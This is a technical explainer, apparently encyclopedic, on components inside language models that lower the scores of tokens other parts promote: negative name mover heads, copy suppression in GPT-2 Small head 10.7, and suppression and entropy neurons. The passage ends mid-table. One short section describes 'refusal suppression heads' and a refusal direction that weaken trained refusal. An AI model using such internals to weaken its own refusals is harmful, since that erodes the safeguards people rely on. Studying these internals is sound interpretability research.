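# Internal components that work against a language model's own trained behaviour

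## What it means for a component to work against a model's output

Language models are neural networks that predict text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who study what computations these networks perform, have repeatedly found parts that lower the score of the token the model goes on to produce. Other parts lower the score of the right answer to a question, or weaken a model's trained tendency to decline harmful requests. A *suppressive component* is an attention head, a neuron or a direction in the model's internal activations whose output lowers the score of a token or behaviour that other parts of the same model promote.

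A model's output is a sum of contributions from many components, and a component "works against" the model when its contribution is negative. Researchers disagree about what purpose the negative contribution serves, if any. Their disagreement is hard to follow without knowing how the model produces the sum and how researchers measure each term.

### From text to scores

A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each position in the text the model computes one number, a *logit*, for every token in that vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities for the next token:

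$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

where $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$. Only differences between logits matter, since adding 5 to all of them leaves every probability unchanged. For two tokens $a$ and $b$ the denominators cancel and $p_a/p_b = e^{z_a - z_b}$, so a lead of 3 logits means odds of about 20 to 1. In the main phase of training, pretraining, an optimisation algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make the tokens that actually came next in a huge body of text more probable. The penalty for each prediction, the cross-entropy loss, is $-\log p$ of the true next token. It is close to zero for a confident correct prediction and grows without limit as the probability of the true token approaches zero.

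Most current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. Each layer has a set of attention heads followed by a block of neurons (the MLP, or feedforward block). The *residual stream*, a running vector at each position in the text, connects the layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how every layer reads from this stream and adds its result to it, so the stream at any depth is the sum of the original token embedding and everything the earlier layers have added. No layer overwrites the stream, so a layer can remove something only by adding its negative. This is one reason to expect some subtraction in any transformer, even one that works well.

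At the end a fixed matrix, the unembedding $W_U$, converts the final state into logits. Multiplying a sum by a matrix gives the same result as multiplying each term and then adding, so the logits split into one share per component. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write this out in a form that comes to

$$\text{logits} = \Big(x_0 + \sum_{l,h} \text{head}_{l,h} + \sum_{l} \text{MLP}_{l}\Big)\, W_U$$

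where $x_0$ is the embedding, $l$ counts layers and $h$ counts heads. There are two wrinkles. A normalisation step rescales the vector just before the unembedding, so the shares are exact only if one holds that scale fixed. And the shares add up in logits only. The softmax is strongly nonlinear, as *IG-Lens* (2026) points out, so a head's share of a logit is not a share of the probability.

An attention head moves information from earlier positions to the current one, and it has two separable parts. The query-key or *QK circuit* determines where the head looks: it compares a query vector from the current position with a key vector from each position up to and including that one, and a softmax turns the matches into attention weights that sum to 1. The output-value or *OV circuit* determines what the head writes, given where it looked. In symbols, the head's output at position $i$ is

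$$h_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, x_j W_{OV}$$

with $A_{ij}$ the attention weight on position $j$ and $x_j$ the residual stream there. Many heads copy. In one of the single-layer models that Elhage and colleagues took apart, 10 of the 12 heads had OV circuits that mostly raised the logit of whatever token the head attended to. But nothing in the architecture favours the plus sign. Keep the attention pattern, flip the sign of $W_{OV}$, and the result is a head that finds the same token and lowers it. (A neuron is simpler. It reads only the current position, computes a single activation number, and adds that number times a fixed vector to the stream.)

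### The indirect object task

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known heads with a flipped sign. The paper studies how GPT-2 Small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 heads each, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object, rather than "John", the subject. The usual measure is the *logit difference*, the indirect object's logit minus the subject's. Across 100,000 sentences generated from templates, the model gave the indirect object the higher logit 99.3% of the time. The mean logit difference was 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 for the indirect object over the subject. The indirect object's mean probability was only 49% because many other words can follow "to".

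Wang and colleagues traced this behaviour to 26 heads in seven classes. Some heads detect that John has occurred twice. Others, the S-inhibition heads, use that signal to turn later heads' attention away from John. Three *name mover heads*, 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer, then head, counting from zero), mainly carry out the last step. They attend strongly to Mary, with an average attention weight of 0.59, and copy the name into the output. To check that these heads copy names in general, Wang and colleagues passed one name at a time through each head's OV circuit. That name was among the top five logits more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

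Wang and colleagues replaced each head's direct contribution to the logits with its contribution on a sentence containing three unrelated names, a technique they call path patching. The logit difference fell when they patched the name movers but rose when they patched heads 10.7 and 11.10, so in the ordinary run these two heads had been reducing the model's preference for Mary. Both attend to names just as the name movers do, and with the sign of the OV circuit reversed they pass the copying test 98% of the time, compared with 12% for an average head. Wang and colleagues named them *negative name mover heads*.

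A toy sum with invented numbers shows what this amounts to. Suppose John's logit is 10.0, and Mary's logit comes from the following contributions.

| Contribution to Mary's logit | Value |
|---|---|
| Everything except the four heads below | 10.0 |
| Head A | +2.0 |
| Head B | +1.5 |
| Head C | +1.0 |
| Head D | −1.5 |
| Total | 13.0 |

Mary leads by 3.0, or about 20 to 1. Without head D's term, Mary would still win, with a lead of 4.5, or about 90 to 1. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) report in *Copy Suppression* that the real negative heads on this task also lower the prediction, but not by enough to change the model's top choice.

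Wang and colleagues speculated that the negative heads might help the model "hedge" and so avoid a high loss when it is wrong, which could explain why training leaves head D in place. In the toy example, if the two names are the only candidates, head D raises the loss from about 0.01 to 0.05 when Mary is right and lowers it from 4.51 to 3.05 when John is right. Head D therefore lowers the average loss once Mary is wrong more than about one time in forty. GPT-2 Small picks the wrong name in fewer than one in a hundred of the templated sentences, so if the real heads are a hedge, the benefit probably comes from other kinds of text.

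### Measuring one component

The toy table is a small example of *direct logit attribution*, which multiplies the vector a component adds to the residual stream by the unembedding column for a given token. The result is the component's direct contribution to that token's logit. The S-inhibition heads raise Mary's logit indirectly, by changing where the name movers attend, so direct logit attribution doesn't measure that effect. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) adds that the measure degrades with distance from the output, and says this is why earlier searches for components that compensate for damage found only late-layer ones.

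A component can also have a negative share because it erases what an earlier component wrote. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a head in the first layer of a four-layer model whose output later heads routinely erase. Six of the eight heads in the third layer wrote the negative of that output, and together they removed about 90% of it. On a sentence about a cupboard, direct logit attribution credited the first-layer head with raising "bottom" over "top". The credit did not change when the researchers fed that head unrelated text, so it did not depend on the cupboard sentence. In a table such as the one above, the erasing heads would appear to work against the model's output, but they may only be clearing space in the stream for other information.

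Researchers use the *logit lens* to see what a model is predicting partway through its computation. They apply the final unembedding to the residual stream at an intermediate layer, which gives the prediction the model would make if it skipped all the later layers. Claims such as "earlier layers predict this token" usually rest on this method, but it is imprecise. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) shows that in one model it systematically favours some vocabulary items until the end of the network, and that it does badly on several other models. The paper proposes the tuned lens as a remedy, which trains a small correction for each layer.

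Some properties do not correspond to any single token, so researchers train a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that uses a model's activations to predict, for example, whether a sentence is positive or whether the model is about to refuse. The probe gives a direction in activation space, which researchers can use to check which heads push along it and which push the opposite way. Ferrando and colleagues stress that an accurate probe shows that activations correlate with labels, but does not show whether the model uses that information.

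*Ablation* tests use more directly. The experimenter replaces a component's output, reruns the rest of the model and looks at what changed. If the correct answer's score goes up, the component was holding it down. The replacement can be

- zero (zero ablation);
- the component's average output over some set of prompts (mean ablation);
- its output on one other prompt (resample ablation).

The measured effect of an ablation depends on what replaces the component's output. Wang and colleagues found that replacing it with zeros gave noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on the average value of what they read. They instead used the average output over sentences with three unrelated names, which removes the information about who is who but keeps the grammar. Other components can also change the result. When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name mover heads at once, the logit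 difference fell by only 5% because other heads changed their contributions, an effect known as self-repair.

The choice of metric can hide a suppressive component. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, repeated the search for important heads on the name task. They changed the second "John" to "Mary", restored one head's original output at a time, and counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean. They detected both negative name movers when they measured logit difference, but only one when they measured the probability of the correct name. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) advises caution with probability in general because most effects add up in logits, while probability exaggerates effects near a threshold and flattens them elsewhere. A study that used only probabilities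 and found no opposing components is therefore weak evidence that there are none.

### Four things a component can oppose

The literature uses "negative", "suppressing" and "opposing" for components that lower quite different things. At least four targets need keeping apart.

A component can work against a token that earlier layers promote. McDougall and colleagues define *negative heads* as heads that mainly reduce the model's confidence in particular tokens. After "All's fair in love and", the early layers of GPT-2 Small promote a second "love". Head 10.7 reduces that prediction, an operation called copy suppression, and "war" becomes more likely. *Anti-induction heads* are a related case. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines an *induction head* by its behaviour on repeated random text, where it finds an earlier occurrence of the current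 token and promotes the token that followed it. An anti-induction head finds the same place but suppresses that token. Both definitions apply whether the suppressed token is right or wrong.

A head can suppress a token without opposing the correct answer, because which answer is correct depends on the task. Han-yu Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, gave small Pythia models four labelled examples of a hidden rule and asked for the label of a fifth case. Some heads, the *writers*, supported the label the rule required. Others, the *cancellers*, lowered that label's score, and zero-ablating them raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points. By contrast, the head that Dahiya and Blondin (2026) followed through training on the Mary-and-John task, in *Copying Before Suppression*, lowers the score of John, the wrong name, and so helps the model answer correctly. *Transformers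 Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) describes similar heads in a model that fills digits into a grid. They lower the scores of digits already present in a column, as the puzzle requires.

A component can also oppose a behaviour instilled by *post-training*, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions and declines some requests. The main example is refusal. Because a refusal spans whole sentences, researchers tend to measure it with a probe or a direction in the activations (the refusal direction) instead of one token's logit. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) probed reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, and found a small fraction of heads whose contributions correlate strongly and negatively with refusal, which it calls *refusal suppression heads*.

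Finally, a component can work against an experimenter's intervention. When someone ablates one component, others may shift in a way that restores part of the lost behaviour. This opposition may not be visible in ordinary use. Ahmad and colleagues argue that the shift only exposes a fixed coupling that existed before the intervention, and they call components with this property *counterweights*.

Evidence that a component works against one of these targets doesn't show that it works against another. Head 10.7 lowers the logits of names in GPT-2 Small, but this doesn't show whether it would weaken a refusal, and that can't be tested in GPT-2 Small because the model had no refusal training. The loss of accuracy caused by a canceller was measured in one model on one task. In Han-yu Wang's experiments, a group of heads that acted as cancellers on one rule task supported the correct answers when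 the task was to give antonyms. A probe score for refusal is a different quantity from a logit, and a head that lowers that score may not affect factual answers. One head can have more than one target. Head 10.7 lowers the logit of "Mary" in the ordinary run and also accounts for part of the recovery when the name movers are removed, but McDougall and colleagues had to run a separate experiment to learn this.

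### Three views of why they exist

On the *calibration view*, suppressive components correct overconfidence, which brings the model's probabilities closer to how often it is right. A head such as 10.7 slightly raises the loss on predictions the model gets right, but greatly lowers it on those the model gets wrong.

The *training-artifact view* holds that the opposition is left over from training. Some components learn a crude rule early, others later learn to offset it, and the finished model contains both.

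On the *goal-conflict view*, suppression is a sign of conflicting objectives inside the model, such as continuing a text in the most likely way and declining a harmful request. Different components serve each objective, and the output depends on which components have the stronger effect for a given prompt.

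## The calibration view: heads that suppress copied words

The best evidence for the calibration view comes from attention head 10.7 of GPT-2 Small, which papers often write as L10H7. On the Mary-and-John task, this head lowers the score of the correct name. But that task uses template sentences, and GPT-2 Small learned from web pages, so the head could still be useful elsewhere. McDougall and colleagues therefore studied it on OpenWebText, an open imitation of the model's training data. They found that the head mostly does copy suppression there, and that this reduces the model's loss on average.

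### Copy suppression in three steps

McDougall and colleagues define copy suppression as a sequence of three steps. On "All's fair in love and" it runs like this:

1. *Prior copying.* Earlier layers promote a token that already occurs in the text. By the time the residual stream at "and" reaches layer 10, it contains a strong prediction of a second "love".
2. *Attention.* That prediction shapes the head's query at "and". The query matches the key at the earlier "love", so the head attends there.
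3. *Suppression.* The head's OV circuit converts what it reads at "love" into a vector that points away from the unembedding of "love". Adding this vector to the stream lowers the logit of "love".

None of the steps involves "war", which gains only because the probabilities have to sum to 1. Suppose that "love" and "war" are the only two candidates, with logits of 5 and 4 before the head acts, and that the head then lowers "love" by 2. The probability of "war" goes from 27% to 73%:

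$$\frac{e^4}{e^5+e^4} \approx 0.27 \qquad\longrightarrow\qquad \frac{e^4}{e^3+e^4} \approx 0.73$$

The subtraction lowers the loss by 1 when "war" comes next and raises it by 1 when "love" does. Whether it helps depends on how often the copied word is wrong, as with head D in the earlier toy sum.

In web text, predicting that an earlier word will repeat is often wrong. After "Millions of Adobe users picked easy-to-guess", the early layers of GPT-2 Small promote another "Adobe", but the next word is "passwords". After "successfully stopped cocaine and", they promote "cocaine" again, but the next word is "alcohol".

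To see how typical such cases are, McDougall and colleagues replaced the head's output with its average and looked for the completions on which the loss rose most. The top 5% of completions accounted for half of all the loss reduction the head provides. The researchers sampled from this top group and counted a case as copy suppression if it met a condition for each step:

- a token already in the text was among the model's ten most confident predictions at the head's input, by the logit lens;
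- that token was one of the two the head attended to most;
- that token was among the ten whose logits the head lowered most.

Of the sampled cases, 80% met all three conditions. The sample covers only cases where the head was most useful, so it doesn't show what the head does in other cases.

### What the weights show

The head's weights give evidence that does not depend on a choice of text. McDougall and colleagues examined the OV circuit by asking, for every token in the vocabulary, which logits the head would change if it attended to that token alone. The answers form a square matrix with one row and one column per token. With vectors written as columns, so that the product reads from right to left, it is

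$$W_U\, W_{OV}\, \mathrm{MLP}_0(W_E)$$

where $W_E$ is the embedding matrix and $\mathrm{MLP}_0$ is the first block of neurons. (The researchers include that block because later parts of GPT-2 Small seem to identify tokens from its output more than from the raw embedding. Deleting the raw embedding from the stream after the first block even lowered the loss slightly, from 3.047 to 3.044.) Each column lists the logit changes that follow from attending to one token, and the diagonal entry is the change to that token's own logit. In a copying head the diagonal is strongly positive.

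In head 10.7 the diagonal entry is strongly negative. It was among the ten most negative in its column for 84.70% of the tokens in the vocabulary, and in the lowest 5% for 98.86%. These percentages weight rare and common tokens equally. The exceptions are mainly function words such as "of", "the" and "that", which make up a large part of any real text. They may not need suppressing, since one "the" does little to predict another and there is little reason for earlier layers to copy it. On real text, the attended token was among the ten most suppressed in 78.24% of the position pairs where the head's attention exceeded 10%, close to the 84.70% found from the weights.

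The head also suppresses words closely related to the one it attends to. In 42% of the pairs, the attended token was among the ten most suppressed tokens but was not the most suppressed. In 90% of those cases, the most suppressed token was a related form, such as "prison" for "prisons" or "wrapping" for "Wrap". McDougall and colleagues suggest that "semantic copy suppression" would be a better description.

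For the QK circuit, the corresponding matrix is $W_U\, W_{QK}\, \mathrm{MLP}_0(W_E)$. Its query side uses unembedding vectors, which are the directions in the stream that raise each token's logit. The row for "love" shows how strongly the head would attend to each token in the vocabulary if the stream held a pure prediction of "love". For 95.72% of tokens, the largest entry in the token's row was the one for the token itself. This means the head will tend to attend to a token in the text if the stream predicts that token.

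The head responds to what the model is about to predict, rather than to the current word. McDougall and colleagues tested this because GPT-2 Small uses one matrix for both embedding and unembedding, so a head that looked for earlier copies of the current word might produce the same pattern. When they replaced the prediction on the query side with the current token's representation, the match became much weaker.

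*Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024) reaches a compatible result with a separate method that scores heads for particular relations using only their weights. The method classified both of GPT-2 Small's negative name mover heads as performing the suppressing variant of name copying.

The attention half of the account is less well supported than the 95.72% figure suggests. The matrix describes an idealised query that contains only one prediction, whereas a real query contains much more. When McDougall and colleagues restricted the head's real queries to the unembedding directions, they recovered less of its behaviour than they had hoped. Something else in the residual stream also influences the head's attention, but they did not identify it.

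### Deleting everything except copy suppression

To measure how much of the head's behaviour the three steps cover, McDougall and colleagues devised a two-part method called *copy-suppression-preserving ablation* (CSPA), which deletes everything else the head does. If the model's predictions hardly change, copy suppression accounted for most of the head's contribution.

The OV part of CSPA restricts what the head writes. It projects the vector that the head brings from each earlier position onto the unembedding of the token there, and keeps the result only if it is negative. When the head attends to "love", for example, it can only lower the logit for "love". The QK part keeps only the vectors from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model most strongly predicts at the current position, and replaces the others with their averages.

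The comparison uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If $\pi$ is the model's normal distribution over next tokens and $\pi'$ the distribution after an ablation, the divergence is

$$D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi') = \sum_i \pi_i \ln\frac{\pi_i}{\pi'_i}$$

which is zero when the ablation changes nothing. McDougall and colleagues averaged it over OpenWebText for CSPA and for plain mean ablation (MA) of the head's direct effect on the logits, and defined

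$$\text{effect explained} = 1 - \frac{\overline{D}_{CSPA}}{\overline{D}_{MA}}$$

CSPA explained 76.9% of the effect. The OV part alone explained 81.1% and the QK part alone 95.2%. Ignoring all but the most strongly predicted tokens therefore loses little of the effect, and most of the shortfall comes from confining the output to a single direction. That restriction probably discards some of the suppression of related forms like "prison". In the one percent of completions where mean ablation changed the predictions most, CSPA explained 88.1%.

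Most of the head's usefulness comes from its direct effect on the logits, so that is the right effect to test. Ablating the direct path raised the average loss by 0.0102, compared with 0.0016 for all the indirect paths through later components. An increase of 0.0102 means the model gives the true next token about 1% less probability, in relative terms. That is a large effect for one of GPT-2 Small's 144 heads, but small next to the model's total loss of about 3.03.

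An ablation can score 76.9% while preserving a much smaller share of a head's effect on the logits, because divergence grows roughly with the square of a change in logits. In the example with "love" and "war", an ablation that kept half of the 2-logit reduction would leave the two words level at 50%, yet it would score 76%. McDougall and colleagues also used measures based on loss. CSPA recovered 82% of the head's net effect on the loss but only 45% of the absolute change, in which increases and decreases don't cancel. They attribute the low figure to the many completions on which the head is not very useful.

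For comparison, McDougall and colleagues applied the same ablations to every head in the last three layers. Head 10.7 scored highest, at 76.9%, but many heads that have nothing to do with copy suppression scored above 50%. The gap between 10.7 and those heads is therefore better evidence of copy suppression than the 76.9% alone.

### Anti-induction heads

Before anyone had described copy suppression, Olsson and colleagues noticed a few anti-induction heads in their models with more than 16 layers. They called these "anti-copying prefix-search" heads and listed them among their unexplained curiosities. McDougall and colleagues suspected that many of these heads were copy suppressors in a different setting.

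When a random sequence repeats, as in "A B … A", induction heads promote B. The residual stream then contains a prediction of B, and B already occurs in the text, so the conditions for copy suppression are met. A copy-suppressing head attends to the earlier B and lowers the prediction of B. The induction heads match the current A to the earlier one. The copy-suppressing head only acts on their output, though it looks as if it found the earlier A itself and suppressed the token that followed.

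McDougall and colleagues tested this by scoring heads from several model families on two tasks. They measured how strongly each head directly suppressed the repeated token in sequences of repeated random tokens, and the correct name in the Mary-and-John task. Among heads with positive scores on both, the two scores were strongly correlated, and head 10.7 ranked highest on both. Wang and colleagues had already seen a hint of this, since their negative name mover heads also wrote against the next token on repeated random sequences. Random tokens contain no names or grammar, so what these heads do on the name task can't depend on information about who received the drink.

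The evidence supports only the claim that these are often the same heads. A correlation among heads that score positively on both tasks leaves out heads that oppose the answer on only one. When McDougall and colleagues repeated the comparison with copy suppression measured on ordinary web text, they found some heads that showed only one of the two behaviours.

### Copy suppression in other models

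A general account of calibration should apply beyond GPT-2 Small. McDougall and colleagues ran the QK test on every head of GPT-2 Medium, the next size up. Two heads stood out, both among the three most negative heads on the name task. This only partly replicates the earlier result, because the test covers the heads' attention but not the whole mechanism, and the third negative head did not stand out.

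They also found copy suppression in Pythia, a family of open models from the research group EleutherAI, though the effect was weaker. Pythia is a useful check because it lacks two features of GPT-2 that could by themselves have encouraged such heads. GPT-2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, which biases the model towards repeating each token. It was also trained with dropout, which randomly deletes activations and might encourage components that can compensate for one another's loss. Copy suppression can evidently arise without these features, though the shared matrix might help to explain why the strongest cases are in GPT-2.

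*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) tracked copy suppression heads through the training of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The heads appeared at about the same point in models of different sizes, around the time the models learned the name task, and they helped on that task. Both names are strong predictions by the time these heads act, and the heads lower the one that occurs more often in the sentence, which is the wrong one. The same operation that reduces GPT-2 Small's preference for "Mary" therefore increases Pythia's preference for the correct name.

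The evidence for specialised suppressors is weaker in larger models. In the versions of Meta's Llama-2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters, McDougall and colleagues found heads that suppress copies on web text, but with much smaller effects on the logits. On the name task, they found no division into positive and negative heads. They suggest that models with more heads spread the work among them. *Promote, Suppress, Iterate* (2025) reports a similar pattern on questions with several correct answers, such as the cities of a country, where a model has to avoid repeating an answer it has already given. Across the models studied, which include Llama-3-8B, most heads contributed moderately to both promoting and suppressing tokens. A specialised suppressor like head 10.7 may be a feature of small models.

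### Why overconfidence costs loss

Copy suppression describes what the head does. The calibration view is a claim about why this is useful, based on how the training loss treats confidence.

Suppose that in some kind of context a copied word turns out to be right 70% of the time. If the model gives it probability $p$, the average loss, treating everything else as one alternative, is

$$L(p) = -0.7\ln p - 0.3\ln(1-p)$$

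The average loss is 0.93 if the model assigns the word a probability of 95%, and 0.61 if it assigns 70%. At 95%, the loss is 0.05 when the word is right and 3.00 when it is wrong. At 70%, the losses are 0.36 and 1.20. Moving from 95% to 70% adds about 0.3 to the loss on each success and removes about 1.8 on each failure, so it reduces the average loss even though the word is right most of the time.

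In logits, the stated 95% corresponds to a lead of 2.9 over the alternative and the true frequency of 70% to a lead of 0.85, so a component that subtracted 2.1 from the copied word would minimize the average loss. The slope of the loss with respect to the lead is the stated probability minus the true frequency. Training therefore pushes the lead down while the model is overconfident and stops when the stated probability equals the true frequency.

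This shows that training would favour *some* reduction in the copied word's logit. It does not show that the reduction must come from a separate head, because training could also have weakened the heads that do the copying. A separate head may help because it can act late. Head 10.7 is in the second-last layer, after many earlier components have built up the prediction together. Those components don't have access to the total, so they cannot correct for an overshoot, but a late head can. It can also act on copied words alone, whereas shrinking all the logits by a common factor would make the model less confident about everything.

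### Measuring entropy and overconfidence

If the calibration view is right, GPT-2 Small should be more overconfident without head 10.7. McDougall and colleagues looked at this in two ways.

The researchers first looked at entropy, $-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability across tokens. It is zero when the model is certain of one token. For two tokens at 95% and 5% it is 0.20, and at 70% and 30% it is 0.61. For each head, the researchers compared the entropy of the model's final prediction with the entropy after subtracting that head's output. Most heads lowered it, as expected of components that help narrow down the next word. Head 10.7 raised it and stood out the most. The other negative heads, 11.10 and 8.10, were also noticeable.

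A head could raise entropy just by adding random noise, so higher entropy doesn't imply better calibration. A more relevant measure uses a *calibration curve*, which groups predictions by the probability the model assigned them and plots how often those in each group come true. For a perfectly calibrated model, the curve is a straight diagonal. McDougall and colleagues compared the gap between GPT-2 Small's curve and the diagonal with the gap for a model that is always completely certain, producing a score of 0 for perfect calibration and 1 for total overconfidence. By this measure, most heads make the model more overconfident, but head 10.7 reduces its overconfidence, again more than any other head does.

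McDougall and colleagues write that removing the head's direct effect is enough to turn the model from overconfident to underconfident, but this contradicts their own plot. The plot shows that the head lowers overconfidence, so removing it should make the model more overconfident. The entropy result agrees with the plot, since the model concentrates its probability on fewer tokens without the head. The paper's sentence most likely has the direction reversed. In either direction the effect is strikingly large, since a single head is enough to switch the model between overconfidence and underconfidence.

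The score pools all of the model's predictions, but the calibration view concerns only those where earlier layers predict a repeated word. A more direct test would compare the probability the model gives that word with how often it actually comes next in those cases, with and without the head. McDougall and colleagues similarly propose checking whether the head helps most on completions where the model would otherwise give a wrong token a very high probability.

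They write that better calibration may be "merely incidental" and have nothing to do with why such heads form. One of their three theories is that the heads might develop to correct crude copying by earlier layers, which would make lower overconfidence a side effect. In an overconfident model, nearly anything that lowers strong predictions will raise entropy and reduce overconfidence, so the measurements fit the calibration view but would look much the same if that view were wrong about the heads' purpose.

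### A copy suppressor that raises confidence

A much smaller model shows that copy suppression and lower confidence do not always occur together. In *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, Urdshals and Urdshals (2025) trained one-layer transformers with two attention heads to sort lists of ten numbers. When neighbouring numbers in the sorted lists were close together, the two heads attended to the same places, but one learned to copy numbers from the list and the other developed the negative diagonal of a copy suppressor.

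Replacing the suppressor's output with its average left the model's accuracy unchanged and raised its loss slightly. It also raised the entropy, so the suppressor had been making the model's predictions more confident. Urdshals and Urdshals propose a broader version of the calibration idea, in which such heads adjust the copying head in whichever direction improves predictions on the training data. On this view, the heads reduce confidence where copying often fails, as in web text, and increase it where copying nearly always succeeds, as in sorting.

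That lets the word "calibration" still apply, but a view that allows a head to push confidence either way is harder to refute. The comparison with GPT-2 Small is also loose. The toy model's two heads are in the same layer, so the suppressor can't read the copier's output and can't be reacting to an overconfident prediction. Still, the result shows that a negative diagonal in a head's OV circuit is not enough to show that the head makes its model less confident.

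### How much the study establishes

*Case Study*, a later online assessment, rates the evidence for copy suppression against a list of criteria as "causally suggestive", one step below a supported mechanism. It credits the finding for its specificity but notes that McDougall and colleagues used only one ablation method and gave no confidence intervals. They also did not measure whether a stronger copying signal produces stronger suppression, or determine why the head suppresses some copies and not others. The assessment suggests that copy suppression may be a by-product of a more general operation, such as detecting novelty. Its claim that nobody tested other models is mistaken, given the results on GPT-2 Medium, Pythia and Llama-2. It also lists the order in which copying and suppression develop as untested, but Dahiya and Blondin have since found that copying develops first in Pythia.

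Another gap on its list is that the study only removed the head and never amplified it. Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025) did amplify it in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, a replication of earlier work on how models choose between a remembered fact and a false statement in the prompt. Their prompts had the form "Redefine: The official language of Australia is Indonesian. The official language of Australia is". GPT-2 usually repeats the falsehood, and it gave the true answer to only 412 of 10,000 such prompts. When the researchers made heads 10.7 and 11.10 attend five times as strongly to the false word, the count rose to 5,032, and at ten times it reached 5,274. When they did the same to randomly chosen heads in the same layers, the model still mostly repeated the falsehood.

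The two heads suppress the copied word whether it is true or false. Campregher and colleagues tested this by putting the true answer into the prompt, so that the model only had to repeat it. When they amplified the heads, the share of correct answers fell below 90% at a factor of five and below 70% at a factor of ten. The word that replaced the copied one depended on which other words the model was promoting. With the falsehood in the prompt and the heads amplified by a factor of ten, GPT-2 gave the true answer 71% of the time when that answer was also part of the subject's name, but only 23% of the time when it was not.

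This fits calibration over a whole body of text, which requires only that copied words get too much probability on average. It does not fit the idea that the head suppresses only the copies that are wrong. McDougall and colleagues' data on individual completions also count against that idea. On OpenWebText, head 10.7 raised the loss on almost as many completions as it lowered it. This is not unusual, since most heads in the last three layers raised the loss on more than a quarter of completions. Head 10.7's overall benefit comes largely from a small share of cases where the copied word was badly wrong.

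## Neurons that lower the model's confidence

Head 10.7 lowers the logits of copied words, and individual neurons near the end of the network lower confidence in other ways. *Suppression neurons* lower the logits of a set of related tokens, such as years. *Entropy neurons* shrink the gaps between all the logits without favouring any token. *Token frequency neurons* move the prediction towards or away from the distribution of token frequencies in the training text. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, described suppression neurons and proposed a role for entropy neurons. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, then worked out how entropy neurons operate and discovered token frequency neurons.

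### Suppression neurons

Each neuron writes a fixed vector $w_{out}$, and the product $W_U w_{out}$ gives the neuron's effect on each token's logit. Gurnee and colleagues computed this product for the neurons of five GPT-2 Medium models trained from different random starting weights. Some neurons have little effect except on one group of related tokens. Prediction neurons raise the group's logits, and suppression neurons lower them. One suppression neuron lowers the logits of tokens that contain an open parenthesis. Another lowers the logits of the numbers from 1700 to 2050, which in ordinary text are mostly years.

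Prediction neurons become more common from about halfway through the network, but at the very end the balance shifts abruptly to suppression neurons. This pattern appeared in all five models and largely held in five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) counted both kinds in newer models, including some that run one block of layers several times. In most of these looped models, the neurons are in the final layers, which run only once. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) reports possibly related "depletion" neurons in later layers, but offers only a hypothesis about their role.

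A neuron that suppresses years fires far more often when the next token is a year. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that it fires when a year is plausible but not certain. The same model also has several neurons that promote years. If each neuron makes somewhat independent errors, their sum could estimate the chance of a year better than any one of them does, which would be calibration for a class of tokens. But the evidence is a pattern of firing that would look much the same if late neurons were only offsetting early ones that training had left too strong.

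### How an entropy neuron works

Gurnee and colleagues found that forcing the activation of neuron 945, in the last layer of one of the GPT-2 Medium models, to higher values sharply raised the entropy of the model's predictions. The neuron had puzzled them because its weight norm, the overall size of its weights, was the 15th largest in the model, yet its effects on the logits varied less from token to token than any other neuron's. Since only differences between logits affect the predictions, the neuron seemed to do almost nothing, but weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, should have shrunk a useless neuron.

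The neuron works through layer normalization, the rescaling step just before the unembedding. Leaving out some learned constants, which one can fold into $W_U$, the step is

$$\mathrm{LN}(x) = \frac{x-\bar{x}}{\sigma(x)}, \qquad \sigma(x)=\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\textstyle\sum_k (x_k-\bar{x})^2}$$

where $d$ is the number of coordinates in the residual stream and $\bar{x}$ is their average. The same $\sigma$ divides every component's contribution, so a neuron that increases $\sigma$ weakens all the others.

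Most vectors that increase $\sigma$ would also change particular logits. Entropy neurons largely avoid this by writing in directions that the unembedding matrix shrinks to nearly zero. Stolfo and colleagues found these directions in GPT-2 Small with a singular value decomposition, which ranks directions by how strongly the matrix amplifies them. The last dozen or so of the 768 directions have almost no effect on the logits and form an *effective null space*. All six entropy neurons the researchers selected write almost exclusively into this space.

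Suppose the neuron adds a vector $v$ from this space, so that $W_U v \approx 0$. If $z$ are the logits without the neuron and $z'$ the logits with it, then for centred vectors

$$z' = \frac{W_U(x+v)}{\sigma(x+v)} \approx \frac{\sigma(x)}{\sigma(x+v)}\,z$$

Every logit is multiplied by the same factor. If $v$ is at right angles to $x$, the vector gets longer and the factor is below 1. For example, let $x$ have length 30 and $v$ length 40. By Pythagoras the sum has length 50, so the factor is 30/50, or 0.6. With three candidate tokens, the result is:

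| Token | Logit before | Probability before | Logit after | Probability after |
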